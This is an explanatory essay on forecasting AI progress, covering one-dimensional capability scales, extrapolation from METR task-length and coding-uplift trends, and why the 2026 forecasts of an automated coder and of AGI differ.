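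The end of this takeoff is an all-needed event, so the hardest cognitive task determines how much effective compute it takes. A forecaster using the model therefore can't ignore the hard tasks, but can follow one quantity instead of many, because the model ranks all present and future AI systems on a one-dimensional scale, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains. In the model, every capability depends on the same cause, as in the example where all the routes succeed or fail together.

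The size of the gap is hard to estimate, partly because real systems don't fit on such a scale. One approach assumes that the least able people could do about 20% of jobs and the most able could do all of them. Differences in brain size between people then suggest a gap of less than tenfold. But Astral Codex Ten points out that AI could already write coherent essays, which some of those people can't do, when it was still far from automating 20% of jobs. Davidson thought a gap anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold was plausible.

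His model treats research tasks as complements, with a σ of about 0.67. But it leaves out data, the environments in which AI systems practise, and many delays. It also can't predict when AI will become superhuman at one particular thing, such as persuasion. Someone forecasting persuasion can use the model's dates only by assuming that persuasion improves along with everything else.

### Extrapolating from coding

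The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, has tried several scales. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an automated coder mainly from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

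A forecaster who extends this trend must choose the task length at which the event happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, lowered his requirement from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone brings the event forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they didn't know which length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

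They therefore added company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would have to reach about 20 for an automated coder, and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, so an automated coder would arrive about 21 months after August 2026.

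One reader raised the good objection that a speedup can't show whether AI is able to work without people. If people still have to do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, engineers are 20 times faster, but a company that laid them off would finish nothing. The group avoids this problem in its full model by assuming that AI eventually takes over every coding task, because they think it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important ones forever. This assumption may well be right, but the uplift figures don't show that it is.

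All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but the methods are not independent. In the full model, the task-length and revenue methods both depend on one index of AI capability, and the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, though they tried not to look at the results first. If general capability turned out to be a poor guide to coding ability, all three methods could be wrong.

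### What one scale can miss

A narrow measure can improve without limit while a broader one stalls. Forethought points out that even an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that AI perfectly does the kinds of tasks in METR's test, whatever their length. AI might still lack creativity or be bad at learning from few examples. Even unlimited effective compute might not be enough for work that can't be graded automatically, because much recent progress came from training on tasks with machine-checkable answers.

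Naam makes this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside AI companies. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to judge the results, while real research is much messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that AI at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This is good evidence that the chart exaggerates what AI can do in practice, but weaker evidence about a forecast based on uplift, because AI could make researchers much faster without finishing long tasks alone.

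Some forecasters share part of this concern. The AI Futures Project calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". Brendan Halstead, one of its members, thinks sound judgement and alignment (AI reliably doing what its users intend) could become the bottleneck for an automated coder. If they improve more slowly than narrow technical skill, and that skill can't make up for them, the uplift trend would slow. This was one of several reasons he put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from his model's 70%. That is a small reduction for a problem that could break the trend, but the data already reflect some of the effect because untrustworthy AI saves engineers less time.

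### Two forecasts from 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that their median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

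These forecasts are 20 to 22 years apart, but they concern different events. An automated coder has to be good enough at one occupation, while the institute's AGI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short would delay it. The arithmetic above suggests that the definitions explain part of the gap.

They probably don't explain all of it. If an automated coder took 3 years on average, and twenty independent groups of occupations were each as hard to automate as coding, the last group would be automated after about 11 years. For that to happen as late as 2050, some occupations would have to be much harder to automate than coding, or the panel would have to expect slower progress in general.

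The AI Futures Project also forecasts the arrival of something much like the institute's AGI, which it calls "top-expert-dominating AI" and defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They think AI that can replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In their forecast, going from automating that one occupation to automating nearly all of them adds little time, presumably because they expect automated researchers to build the missing capabilities quickly. Someone who doubts this would put the two events much further apart, so the disagreement is partly about substitution.

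However, the panel answered about six months earlier. In those months, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The panel might also have moved its date if it had seen METR's estimate.

Other comparisons show that definitions explain only part of the difference between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but 69 years seems a long time for adoption, and the survey's wording strongly affected the answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition of an automated coder and still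 differed by two years. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was intuition about where progress in coding agents was heading.

### Checks a forecaster can make

A forecaster should define the event precisely before relying on the easiest route. For example, Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. They think this is more likely than not to happen before 2028, while thezvi puts the chance somewhat under 50%. Both forecasts are about the same event, so different definitions can't explain the disagreement.

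The next step is to list what the event needs. Besides code and computing power, AI research needs research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Good code won't be enough if the AI keeps testing bad ideas, so this event is much closer to one that needs all of these inputs than to one that needs only one of them.

The forecaster can then ask whether each need has a replacement. Running more experiments could make up for poor taste if there is enough computing power. Computing power is harder to replace, for the reasons that make estimates of σ for AI research so uncertain. AI may also turn out not to need a replacement for taste. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

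Where a replacement exists, its overhead determines the delay. If one in five of a good researcher's experiments leads to an improvement but only one in twenty of the AI's does, the AI needs four times as many experiments for each improvement. If computing power for experiments grew 3.3-fold a year, like the total supply of AI chips, a fourfold increase would take about 14 months. If the share of successful experiments also kept falling as the easy ideas ran out, the delay could be much longer.

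Finally, the forecaster should look for dependencies shared by the routes or by the pieces of evidence. Better code and better taste may both come from the same larger training runs, so a shortage of chips would delay both. Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways and got results mostly between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the METR report influenced the group more than anything else, and one of the other methods extrapolates Anthropic's own figures on automation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's estimate measures progress by scores on well-specified tests. If Anthropic is improving faster at such tests than at messier research, several of these estimates will be too early for the same reason.
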